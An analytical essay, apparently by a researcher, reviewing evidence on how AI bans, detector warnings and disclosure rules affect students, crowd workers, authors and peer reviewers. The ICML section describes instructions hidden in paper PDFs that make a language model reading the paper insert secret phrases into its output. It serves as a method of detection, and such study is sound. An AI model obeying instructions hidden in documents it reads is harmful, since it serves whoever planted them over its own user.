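These calculations all assume that people know the odds. In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, students often feared false flags that had not happened to them. Some also believed that real AI users escape while honest students get accused. Reddit posts aren't representative, but beliefs like these could change behaviour even if they are wrong. A student who thinks the false positive rate is 20% would value abstaining at −20 in the example above. Secretly using AI and editing the output would then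 look better than honest work, even if the detector caught one edited text in five.

People may also ignore the odds. In the *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) experiment, writers copied from a chatbot about as much whether or not they had been warned about a detector.

Real disclosures don't fit a simple calculation of reputation either. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) models economists who decide whether to acknowledge AI use in a paper. Sole authors who disclose reveal that they used AI themselves, while members of a large team can share the blame, so the model predicts more disclosure from larger teams. In the raw data, sole authors disclosed most often, but team size made no detectable difference in comparisons of papers by the same economist.

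Many people want to follow the rules. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a survey of 95,513 students at 20 American universities, which estimated that about one in ten of those who used AI, and 26% of daily users, had submitted AI-generated content knowing that it might not be allowed. Some students will have hidden the truth, and others may not have known the rules, but the figures would probably be higher if students cheated whenever it benefited them.

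The master's applicants studied by Isley and colleagues were less scrupulous. In the 2025 cycle, 56% submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-generated, despite a ban and a signed statement that they had not used AI. The admissions office did not run a detector, so applicants faced almost no risk of detection, and a place on a competitive programme is worth a lot. If they had all acted purely out of self-interest, we would expect a figure closer to 100%. Some of the other 44% will have used AI in ways the study's detector missed, but others probably abstained because of the rule or because they preferred their own writing.

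We can account for honesty by subtracting a person's aversion to lying, measured in points, from the payoffs of the two hidden options. In the middle column of the payoff table, edited use beats disclosure by only 5 points, so anyone who would give up more than that to avoid lying will disclose. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), which designs audits for self-reported results such as home exams, conversely assumes that some people will misport even when honesty pays, because they make mistakes or do not trust the system. It requires that an audit never leave a truthful person with a lower grade than they deserve. A detector with any false positives cannot guarantee that on its own, but an oral exam that tests what a student knows can come much closer.

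*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists several likely influences on writers: the risk of detection, the penalties, the good and bad impressions that disclosure might make, and how common disclosure is. If few people declare AI use, others may conclude that they don't need to, and the first people to declare it stand out.

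## Experiments: warnings, bans and the cost of admitting AI use

The calculations in the previous section assume that the threat of a detector can change how people write. *Can Humans Detect AI?* tested this. Daniel Tabach of the Georgia Institute of Technology recruited 21 people, mainly through personal contacts, and asked each to write two short opinion pieces, one for remote work and one against it. Everyone had an AI chatbot on the same screen and had to try it before starting. Twelve also saw a notice that a detection tool would analyse their text and that the study would record the score.

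The warning made little difference to how much people copied. Tabach scored each text by its overlap with the chatbot's messages, where 1 means a complete copy. The median was 0.953 for warned writers and 0.978 for the others. Warned writers spent longer on each piece, a median of about 11 minutes against 9. A few of them avoided the chatbot entirely, which no unwarned writer did. Tabach concludes that the warning pushed people towards either heavier use or none. That conclusion rests on a handful of people. The typical warned writer exchanged slightly less text with the chatbot than the typical unwarned one, though a few very long sessions raised the average.

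In the second phase, 251 online judges saw pairs of texts, one from each group, and chose the one they thought a human had written. In 1,999 comparisons, they picked the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time. If every judge had been guessing, a result at least that far from 50% would come up about once in 4,000 tries.

This calculation treats the 1,999 judgments as independent, but they concern only 41 texts by 21 people, so each text appeared in nearly 100 comparisons. If one warned writer has a lively style, 100 judgments will lean the same way for a reason unrelated to the warning. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that person's two texts as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those texts, the figure for warned writers falls to 52.1%, which guessing would produce about 7% of the time. Excluding that writer may be too strict, since the warning could be why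 they wrote without AI. Tabach acknowledges the problem and plans an analysis that accounts for it.

The study's abstract says assignment was random, but participants alternated between the two groups in order of arrival. Alternation can bias a study if the recruiter knows which group comes next and chooses people accordingly, though that seems unlikely when people join through an online link. Dropouts are a bigger concern. Alternation should have produced groups of equal size, but 9 unwarned and 12 warned writers finished, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who finished.

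For institutions, the main limitation is that no rule forbade the writers to use the chatbot and the notice mentioned no penalty. Students who face a ban and a possible hearing might respond quite differently.

### Asking people not to use AI

Researchers who pay people to complete online tasks also want to know whether a human wrote the answers, and some have tested requests and technical obstacles as ways to discourage AI use. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used AI to summarise medical abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned 720 workers on Prolific, a platform for research participants, to nine versions of the same task.

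The researchers asked some workers directly not to use AI and asked others indirectly, by telling them to summarise the abstract in their own words. Some workers saw the abstract as an image, so they could not copy its text, and for others copying and pasting did not work. The table shows the share of AI-written summaries, as estimated by a classifier that the researchers trained for this task.

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
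|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated AI use by a little over 40%. Averaged over the columns, the direct request lowered it from about 24% to 19%, while the indirect request had no significant effect. Each cell has only about 80 workers, so differences between neighbouring cells may be due to chance. Workers who knew that researchers were measuring AI use on such platforms were no less likely to use it, and the detector warning had a similarly weak effect.

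The request may have reduced honesty more than AI use. Among workers who faced no obstacle, the share who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% without a request to 3.0% with a direct one, a much steeper drop than in the classifier's estimates of AI use. This pattern did not hold when copying was disabled; admissions rose instead. Veselovsky and colleagues also identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used AI, for instance because they had pasted in parts of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it.

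These results are from July 2023, and later studies only partly support them. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They detected AI use mainly from what people pasted into the form. On Prolific, 4 of the 50 people who took the ordinary version seemed to use AI, compared with none of the 50 who were first asked not to use it and to promise they wouldn't. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

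Xu and Malkin also disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, compared with about 84% suspected of it in the ordinary survey there. The two figures are not directly comparable, because pasted text was the usual evidence of AI use. Disabling pasting also did not ensure that participants did the work themselves. About 29% answered open questions with replies such as "yes" or with something irrelevant, and about 14% sent no keystroke data, probably because they had disabled the tracking.

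The request had a clearer effect on AI agents, which can fill in a survey without further human help. In February 2026, Anthropic's browser agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts but never completed the version with the request. Completions by Perplexity's agent fell from 21 to 7, and Google's agent refused every time. Today's agents may behave differently.

Prolific reports a larger effect on people. According to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, the company says reminders that AI is not allowed can reduce AI-assisted answers by more than 60%. Prolific has a commercial interest in reassuring researchers, and the guide does not explain how the company arrived at the figure.

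Summarising an abstract is also an unusually tempting task to give to AI. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their records on Prolific. AI had helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Sixty of the assisted submissions had instructions that clearly prohibited AI and had received a payment decision. The researchers running those studies paid for all 60, so a worker who ignored such a ban had little reason to expect a penalty.

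### Admitting AI use anonymously

Sehgal and colleagues also tested whether people are more willing to admit AI use when nobody can identify their answer. They asked some Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them. One version of each list included a statement about using AI, so the difference between the two versions' average counts estimates how many people had done so, without revealing who.

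The direct question gave 11% and the lists gave 14%, a difference small enough to be chance. The chat histories suggest that workers underreported their use, though the small difference alone could mean that they were honest even when asked directly. About 63% of surveyed workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% of the weekly users who shared their histories had used it on at least one study. If those who shared were typical of weekly users, about 43% of all surveyed workers should have answered yes.

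The people who shared their histories may have used AI more than other weekly users, and some workers may have forgotten a single question they asked ChatGPT two years earlier. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that even anonymous surveys miss a lot of AI use.

### Why plagiarism is easier to avoid

Schools had tried to deter copying with software long before ChatGPT. Tabach cites a 2008 study of medical students by Bilic-Zulle and colleagues, in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% across successive year groups after detection software and penalties were introduced. In a 2010 study by Batane at the University of Botswana, plagiarism fell from 20.5% to 16.2% after a warning about Turnitin, with the largest drops among the worst cases.

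The larger fall came where students also faced penalties, which fits the idea that a warning needs consequences to work. But the studies took place at different institutions, and comparing successive year groups cannot rule out other changes from one year to the next. Text-matching software may also miss plagiarism by students who learn to paraphrase.

Even if both reductions are real, they may not carry over to AI. A student who hears that software will look for copied passages knows to put them in quotation marks, cite the source or write something new, and can check the result by comparing the essay with the source. A warning about AI detection gives no such guidance, because there is no list of phrases to avoid, the threshold may be secret, and the student's own prose may get a high score.

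Tabach makes a similar point about the experiment. The notice did not explain what AI-sounding text looks like, so a writer could stop using the chatbot or guess which sentences to change. An honest student might also start writing less formally, even though nothing was wrong with the original essay.

### The lack of trials in real courses

There seems to be no published randomised trial of a detector warning or an AI ban in a real course, although there are large trials of AI in teaching. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors had designed or adapted for their own courses. To measure learning, the researchers counted only supervised, in-person exams, because they did not think an honour code or a written ban was enough to keep AI out. They had not planned this restriction because they had not expected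 AI use on assessments to be a problem.

A trial of bans would need to measure what students do when nobody is watching, so supervised exams would not work as the main measure. Detector scores would miss students who responded by editing AI text more carefully, and a ban might make students less truthful in a survey. Researchers could instead record keystrokes and pasting, as Xu and Malkin did, though students who know they are being recorded may behave differently.

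*AIDetection* (2025) offers weaker evidence, since it is one teacher's account of an undergraduate writing class. Students could use AI if they acknowledged it, but they largely ignored that condition. When the teacher gave them scenarios and asked which uses required an acknowledgement, most struggled to apply the policy, and many thought of Grammarly's AI as a simple text editor. The teacher then required students who had used AI without acknowledging it to email the details. In later assignments, students acknowledged their AI use correctly.

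There was no comparison class, and the teacher explained the rule and enforced it at about the same time, so either could have caused the change. Some students who used AI in the later assignments may also not have declared it. Still, the account suggests that some students break disclosure rules because they misunderstand them, and a heavier penalty would not correct the misunderstanding.

### How disclosure affects trust

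The calculations used r for what a writer loses by disclosing AI use. Several experiments have tried to measure part of that loss by telling only some participants about AI use and comparing their reactions with those of the other participants.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how disclosing AI use affects trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's account of the work, reports that trust fell in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, even if it mentioned only proofreading or said that a person had reviewed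 the AI's output. People who often used AI themselves reacted the same way.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* offers the explanation that people expect a human to do certain kinds of work, and that AI use therefore makes the work seem less typical of the job, less committed and less authentic. An experiment with fictional scenarios supported this, as did a replication.

Readers may also judge the writer before they know how much care went into the work. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, bases this argument on an experiment by Niszczota and Conway with 402 Americans. The participants trusted a scientist less for delegating part of a research project to a language model than to a PhD student, and expected the results to be less accurate. Nobody told them whether the scientist had checked the output. The participants were members of the public, and other researchers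 might have judged the scientist differently.

Disclosing AI use in more detail may not help. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only after the detailed version, although about two thirds of participants said they preferred detailed disclosures. NIH and other institutions ask for a clear description of how AI was used, but the most informative statement may harm the writer most.

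The type of AI use can also matter, at least when the reviewer is an AI system. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no evidence that AI reviewers penalised papers for disclosing AI assistance. Some reviewers marked papers down if an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' supervision, and all of them did so if AI had done all the work.

### When disclosure settles suspicion

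*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Schilke and Reimann. In the study, 69 people with machine-learning expertise rated research abstracts. Some abstracts were human-written originals from before ChatGPT, some were originals edited by a small language model, and the rest were written by the model from the full paper. About half the readers knew which kind they were reading. The others had to guess and got 35 of 98 right, about what chance would give with three options.

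The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Disclosure barely changed average trust in fully AI-written abstracts, although Akpinar and colleagues conclude that it raised trust even in those. The average was significantly above zero among readers who knew and not among those who guessed, but that does not show that the two averages differ. The benefit was much larger for the other two kinds of abstract, though with so few readers even that could partly be chance.

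Readers' comments suggest why knowing whether AI was used might help. Those who had to guess looked for signs of AI, and some treated awkward English as a sign. Readers who knew paid more attention to whether the abstract gave enough evidence for its claims.

The effect of disclosure therefore depends on what readers would otherwise have thought. Suppose a reader's trust is H for a text they are sure a human wrote and A for one they know involved AI. If the writer says nothing, the reader thinks there is a probability q that AI was involved, and also loses u points of trust because the uncertainty itself is distracting or annoying. Trust in the undeclared text is then H − q(H − A) − u. Disclosure changes it to A, so the cost of disclosing is

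(1 − q)(H − A) − u

With H at 10 and A at 6, disclosure lowers the score by 4 points if the reader suspects nothing. If the reader is already 75% sure AI was involved, disclosure lowers it by only 1 point, and if that reader also takes off 2 points for uncertainty, disclosure raises it by 1. Suspicion alone can only shrink the penalty. Disclosure raises the score only if readers also dislike not knowing, or see AI help as an improvement, as the experts may have done with the edited abstracts.

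Most readers may have little suspicion of AI use unless someone prompts them. In *The disclosure dilemma*, Long (2025) showed public health messages to 1,500 people, who did not suspect AI when nothing was disclosed. Disclosing AI use at the start made the messages less credible, and readers retained 17% less of the information. Akpinar and colleagues instead asked half their readers to judge whether AI was involved, which would make almost anyone suspicious.

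Suspicion probably isn't the whole explanation. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust whether or not participants already suspected AI use. Their participants judged a person or a firm, while the machine-learning experts judged a text. Many of those experts also strongly favoured disclosure. The researchers supplied the labels, so no author was admitting anything. Readers could also be sure that an abstract labelled as human was written by a person, which they can't be when a student writes "I did not use AI".

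Writers who don't use AI also lose trust when readers are suspicious. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites evidence that readers trust AI writing less when they believe some texts are AI-written and others are not. Writers who haven't used AI have nothing to disclose, and may need a record of their writing process or other evidence to remove the doubt.

A writer who hides AI use also risks losing more trust later. In Long's experiment, disclosing AI use at the start preserved the credibility of the institution behind the messages, while revealing it afterwards badly damaged trust in the source. Schilke told Ober that trust suffers most when someone else exposes the AI use, for example with a detector. Hiding AI use can therefore harm a writer even without a formal sanction, but only if someone finds out, and writers still rarely declare it in published papers.

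## Peer review: what happened when journals and conferences enforced AI rules

Peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before a journal or conference accepts them, has had a randomised trial of an AI ban. There seems to have been no such trial in a university course. Reviewing is usually unpaid, and a chatbot can draft a review in a minute. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) banned the use of AI in peer review in late 2023 and measured the results with a detector. In 2026 ICML, the machine-learning conference that hid instructions in its PDFs, rejected hundreds of papers because their authors had broken its AI rules when reviewing other papers. ICLR, another large conference in the field, ran detectors on every review but left the judgement to people.

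### The ban at ten cancer journals

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale, who both work for the AACR, examined 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewer comments that ten AACR journals received from 2021 to 2024. They used the detector Pangram, according to infoDOCKET's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025).

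Among texts from before ChatGPT's release, the detector wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%), 13 of 18,303 methods sections (0.07%) and 4 of 12,908 reviewer comments (0.03%). Detections rose steeply from early 2023, and by 2024 the detector flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewer comments. At the earlier error rate, only about 2 of that year's 348 flagged reviewer comments would be false positives.

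The detector could not distinguish between AI writing, translation and editing. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely to use AI as other authors, so help with English may explain much of the AI use in abstracts. The journals required authors to disclose their AI use, which fewer than 25% did, and banned reviewers from using AI.

After the ban took effect, the number of flagged reviewer comments fell from 46 to 34 in the fourth quarter of 2023, then started rising again. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but their counts show a drop of 26%. They may have meant the share of comments that were flagged, but for that to halve, the journals would have had to receive about 48% more total comments than in the previous quarter.

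These numbers are small. If the ban had no effect and a detection was equally likely to fall in either quarter, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 34 would occur about 22% of the time. But detections had been rising before the ban. If they had grown steadily from about zero at the end of 2022, there would have been about 61 in the fourth quarter of 2023, and chance would be a poor explanation for seeing only 34.

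There was also no control group of similar journals without a ban. Something else could have caused the dip, such as a new model whose output the detector recognised less well. Reviewers could also have kept using AI but edited its text more carefully. Any effect was brief, because the 348 detections in 2024 average 87 a quarter, nearly twice the number just before the ban. Evanko and Di Natale do not report any penalties for reviewers who ignored the ban.

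### ICML's hidden phrases

ICML asked reviewers to accept its AI rules in advance and warned in its published policy that it might reject the papers of reviewers who broke them. Authors could require Policy A, which banned reviewers from using AI, or also allow Policy B, which permitted limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors required the ban for 29% of papers. Of the 16,824 reviewers whom ICML asked beforehand, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and 50% would accept either. According to Agarwal and colleagues, no reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the ban.

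The hidden-instruction test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban, about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews it covered. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who had to review other papers because they had submitted their own. ICML rejected all 497 papers they were responsible for, about 2% of all submissions. Their co-authors lost the papers too, even if they had followed the rules. ICML also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the test had flagged more than half of their reviews.

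The organisers put the chance of even one false flag among all the reviews under the ban at one in 10,000. By comparison, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 53 reviews if people had written all 53,000.

A reviewer may use several phrases from ICML's dictionary of 170,000 by coincidence. If a review contains k of them, the chance that ICML drew two of those for that paper is about

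(k ÷ 170,000)²

Assuming seven such phrases in a review, the risk is about one in 590 million per review. Across 53,000 reviews, that adds up to about one in 11,000, close to the organisers' figure.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They explain that it protects people whose prose resembles AI text because the organisers draw the phrases at random, so a reviewer's style has almost no effect on the chance of a match. ICML staff also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only commenting on it.

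### How many reviewers broke the ban

The 795 reviews are a lower bound because the test catches little besides pasted AI output. For example, it misses reviewers who gave a chatbot their own notes to write up but never uploaded the paper. Kim and colleagues, whose team includes five of the conference's organisers, had two other measures of AI use.

| Measure | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
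|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged by the hidden-instruction test | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram rated as AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The second row comes from an anonymous July 2026 survey of reviewers and other conference staff, which received 1,486 responses. The third row comes from 1,000 reviews by people who were willing to follow either policy and whom ICML assigned to one at random.

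The gap between 22.5% and 51.8% probably reflects some underreporting, since false positives alone are unlikely to explain it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, ran Pangram on human reviews from 2017 or earlier, and it flagged none of them. Pangram also labelled as human about 75% of reviews that AI had only polished, so it may have missed some breaches at ICML. However, reviewers' own prose may have become more like AI text since 2017, which would make false positives more likely.

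The survey respondents may also have been more conscientious than other reviewers. Of those who responded, 41% had received ICML's top award for reviewers, compared with 25% of all reviewers, and the survey excluded anyone the test had caught. People who had chosen the ban used less AI than those who would have accepted either policy, but Pangram still rated only 59% of the reviews from the group that chose the ban as human-written.

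### Why the rule did not stop them

The test caught 506 people even though its method was public for almost the entire review period. Reviewers who knew about the hidden text could avoid it, so most of those caught probably had not heard of it or did not think about it. Only 51 of them had more than half of their reviews flagged. The others may have used AI for one or two difficult papers, though the test could also have missed AI use in some of their other reviews.

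Survey respondents who admitted inappropriate or doubtful AI use often blamed their workload and lack of time. Submissions to ICML had grown from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Respondents also said they were unsure which uses were allowed. That uncertainty is more excusable under the permissive policy, where 36.5% of reviewers reported at least one forbidden use, than under a complete ban. However, two months after the review period, about 10% of the surveyed reviewers could not say which policy they had been under.

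Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 62% mentioned the policy. Others wanted to form their own judgement or did not trust AI to assess a paper. Fear of being caught may have mattered less than these reasons, since many respondents doubted that a conference could enforce any AI policy. Several praised the hidden-instruction test but called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

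### What the randomised comparison found

Among reviewers willing to accept either policy, ICML randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. For a separate comparison, ICML randomly selected 10% of the papers whose authors allowed limited AI use and moved them to reviewers under the ban.

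By Pangram's count, ICML's ban lowered the share of reviews with AI involvement from 64.6% to 51.8%, or by about a fifth. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but much of the AI use continued. The 2023 experiment that asked online workers not to use AI found a similar proportional reduction, even though ICML's reviewers had agreed to the rule and risked losing their own papers.

The ban made almost no difference to papers' acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved to the ban and 26.5% of those it had left under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the area chairs, who oversee groups of reviewers, rated them slightly higher. Length may explain about half of the difference in ratings, and the difference disappeared in the comparison of reviews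 of the same paper.

These results do not show that AI reviews are as good as human ones. Kim and colleagues argue that reviewers ignoring the rules can't fully explain the near-zero effects, because the ban did change how much AI reviewers used. But it changed only about 13 reviews in 100. If AI involvement raised a review's score by half a point, the ban would lower the average by only about 0.06 points. The measured difference across the 940 papers was 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.07, which doesn't rule out an effect that small. The area chairs may also have rewarded fluent writing rather than accurate criticism in their ratings.

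### ICLR and the 21% estimate

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, let its 2026 reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content. It publishes its reviews, so outsiders can run detectors on them. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that Pangram's detector labelled 15,899 reviews fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. As a check, Emi ran the same detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and it labelled none fully AI-generated. The article, published on Pangram's own website, urges conferences to adopt AI detection.

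Saha and colleagues tested how different uses of AI affect whether a review gets such a label. They had language models polish old human reviews, expand the main points of human reviews, or write reviews from the paper alone. In the harder of their two test sets, Pangram labelled 3% of the polished reviews and 93% of the expanded ones as AI-written. When the researchers gave the model the paper and did not tell it to preserve the review's content, it often added its own points, and the share of polished reviews labelled as AI-written rose to around 20%.

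Careful polishing therefore explains little of the 21%. Even if reviewers had polished every ICLR review this way, Pangram would have labelled only about 3% of them as AI-written. Expanded notes could explain much more. In the ICML survey, 23% of reviewers under the permissive policy said that AI had turned their notes or bullet points into full text. Those reviewers may have judged the paper themselves even though AI chose most of the words, so the 21% is better read as an estimate of how many reviews AI mostly worded than of how many reviewers let AI judge the paper.

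Emi infers that reviewers outsourced their judgement, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. But reviewers who use AI may be more generous anyway, or may use it more on papers they like. ICML's randomised comparison found no sign that allowing AI raised scores, though it could have missed a moderate effect. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that earlier analyses found AI reviews scored papers more harshly.

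### Using two detectors to prompt a human check

After the complaints about AI reviews, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews needed attention. It would act only if an area chair or a more senior colleague found concrete problems, such as false claims or invented references. The organisers later ran two detectors on all roughly 76,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had labelled as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs could consider this when they reported low-quality reviews, much as they would if a review was too short. In its retrospective, ICLR said it would remove repeatedly reported reviewers from its pool.

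This approach suits a rule that allows AI help but expects reviewers to judge papers themselves. Some bad reviews are also easy to spot without a detector. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because a model failed to read the figures. Another pasted in the chatbot's introductory remarks.

A second detector helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first, but Saha and colleagues do not report how often Pangram and GPTZero were both wrong about the same AI-polished review. In its retrospective, ICLR did not name its two detectors or report how many reviews they flagged, so readers can't tell how often area chairs disagreed with them.

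Reviewers who use a humanizer to avoid being flagged may make a flag more likely. Saha and colleagues ran AI-polished reviews through the humanizer Undetectable AI. A nervous reviewer might do the same even when the rules allow polishing. GPTZero labelled 3% of the reviews as AI-written before the rewriting and 66% afterwards, while Pangram's figure barely changed.

### Consent, evidence and penalties

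The three organisations differed in much more than their choice of software.

| | AACR journals | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Journals imposed a ban | Reviewers agreed to a ban | Conference set one policy for all |
| Evidence | Detector score | Two hidden phrases | Agreement between two detectors |
| Human check | None reported | Staff read every flagged review | Area chairs assessed quality |
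| Penalty | None reported | Rejection of reviewers' own papers | Removal from the pool after repeated poor reviews |

ICML could justify the heaviest penalty because the phrases showed that a review contained output from an AI that had read the paper, and reviewers under the ban had agreed not to use AI at all. The same test flagged about 990 reviews under the permissive policy, where the phrases did not prove a violation, and ICML took no action.

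ICLR's detectors provided weaker evidence, and its reviewers could legitimately use AI, so an automatic penalty would have been much harder to defend. But without one, enforcement depended on how carefully each area chair read the reviews. ICLR did reject submitted papers for invented references, which are easier to verify. At least three people checked each paper its software flagged, and authors could appeal.

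### Rejecting papers on a detector score

A few months after ICML's rejections, NeurIPS, a third large machine-learning conference, relied much more heavily on a detector in its track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. It split each paper into passages of about 100 words and used Pangram to calculate the share that contained AI text.

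The organisers rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and normally allowed no appeal. They rejected 77 of these solely for a Pangram score of at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had another warning sign, such as an author who had submitted several single-author papers. The other 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or had not declared it.

NeurIPS first tested Pangram on 159 papers from another conference, held in 2022, and none had half or more of its text flagged. It also applied several permitted kinds of editing to passages from ten papers, and Pangram falsely flagged none of them. Ten passages are too few to rule out an error rate of one in four for any one kind of editing. Saha and colleagues point out that if Pangram wrongly flags 3% of polished passages and its errors are independent, a paper that AI has only polished is very unlikely to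 have half its text flagged. But an author's style could cause the same error throughout a paper, and the short reviews in Saha and colleagues' study can't be used to measure how often that happens.

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%. Their authors could avoid rejection by providing a version history that showed the paper before and after AI edited it, and by explaining why the edits had not added new substance. An author who had followed the rules but overwritten the earlier draft would struggle to do this. NeurIPS expects process records like these to become standard.

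In 2026, NeurIPS is also testing an AI tool built into its reviewing system. For each paper, the conference randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended access to the tool, or with more structured guidance. A conference that provides the tool can record how consenting reviewers use it instead of guessing from the finished text, but it still can't see how they use other chatbots.

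## Field records: do disclosure rules change what authors declare or do?

ICML and NeurIPS rejected papers over forbidden AI use, but most journals let authors write with AI and ask only that they declare it. A disclosure rule could make authors more open about their AI use or lead them to use AI less. Researchers have looked for both effects in published papers, and some journals have counted authors' answers to questions about AI at submission.

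### AI use in journals with and without a rule

In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025; published in PNAS in February 2026), He and Bu recorded the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated the amount of AI text in the 5.2 million papers those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy in January 2025. Of these 3,585, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. The study therefore mostly compares journals that require disclosure with journals that have no policy.

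He and Bu estimated AI use mainly from the adjectives in abstracts, pooled by month. AI text increased sharply from 2023 in both groups of journals, with no significant difference between the groups in monthly growth. Three other estimation methods showed the same overall trend.

This is good evidence that disclosure rules have not held back AI writing on a large scale. That is unsurprising, because about 97% of these journals explicitly allow AI for writing and editing. Authors who were unsure whether AI was acceptable may have used it more after reading the policy.

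The comparison could have missed a smaller effect. He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so a journal that introduced one in December 2024 is in the policy group for the whole period. Papers also take months to appear, which would delay any visible effect. If a rule made AI use drop once and then grow at the normal rate, comparing growth rates would barely show the drop.

Authors in both groups also received much the same advice. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which set standards for many journals, told authors to declare AI use. When a journal rejects a paper, the author often sends the same text to another journal.

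AI use also varies between journals for reasons unrelated to policy. Among cancer journals run by the same publisher, the AACR, Evanko and Di Natale flagged 12–15% of abstracts at three journals in 2024 and 28–33% at two others.

Researchers may now be able to run a better test by comparing papers from before and after a journal adopted a disclosure rule. The number of journals with such rules rose by nearly 800 between January and October 2025. But He and Bu searched for policies by hand in January and mainly with a web crawler in October, so some of the rules counted as new may be older ones that the first search missed.

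Bans may work differently from disclosure rules, since they forbid AI use itself. The AACR's ban on AI in peer review coincided with a brief dip in flagged reviews, and ICML's ban lowered AI involvement by about a fifth. Only 27 of He and Bu's journals banned authors from using AI, and they did not analyse these journals separately.

### One disclosure for every 40 papers

He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with writing. They found such statements in 76 papers, or about 0.1%. Only 0.01% of papers had one in early 2023, but by the first quarter of 2025 the share had reached 0.43%.

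For that last quarter, they divided the estimated proportion of AI text by the disclosure rate and got about 40. They describe this as 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Given the disclosure rate, this ratio implies that the estimated proportion was about 17%.

That 17% is an estimate of the share of AI wording across a whole group of texts, not the share of papers that contain it. The same figure would result if AI wrote all of 17 papers in every 100, or a third of the text in 51 papers in every 100. In the second case, about 120 papers would contain AI text for every disclosure.

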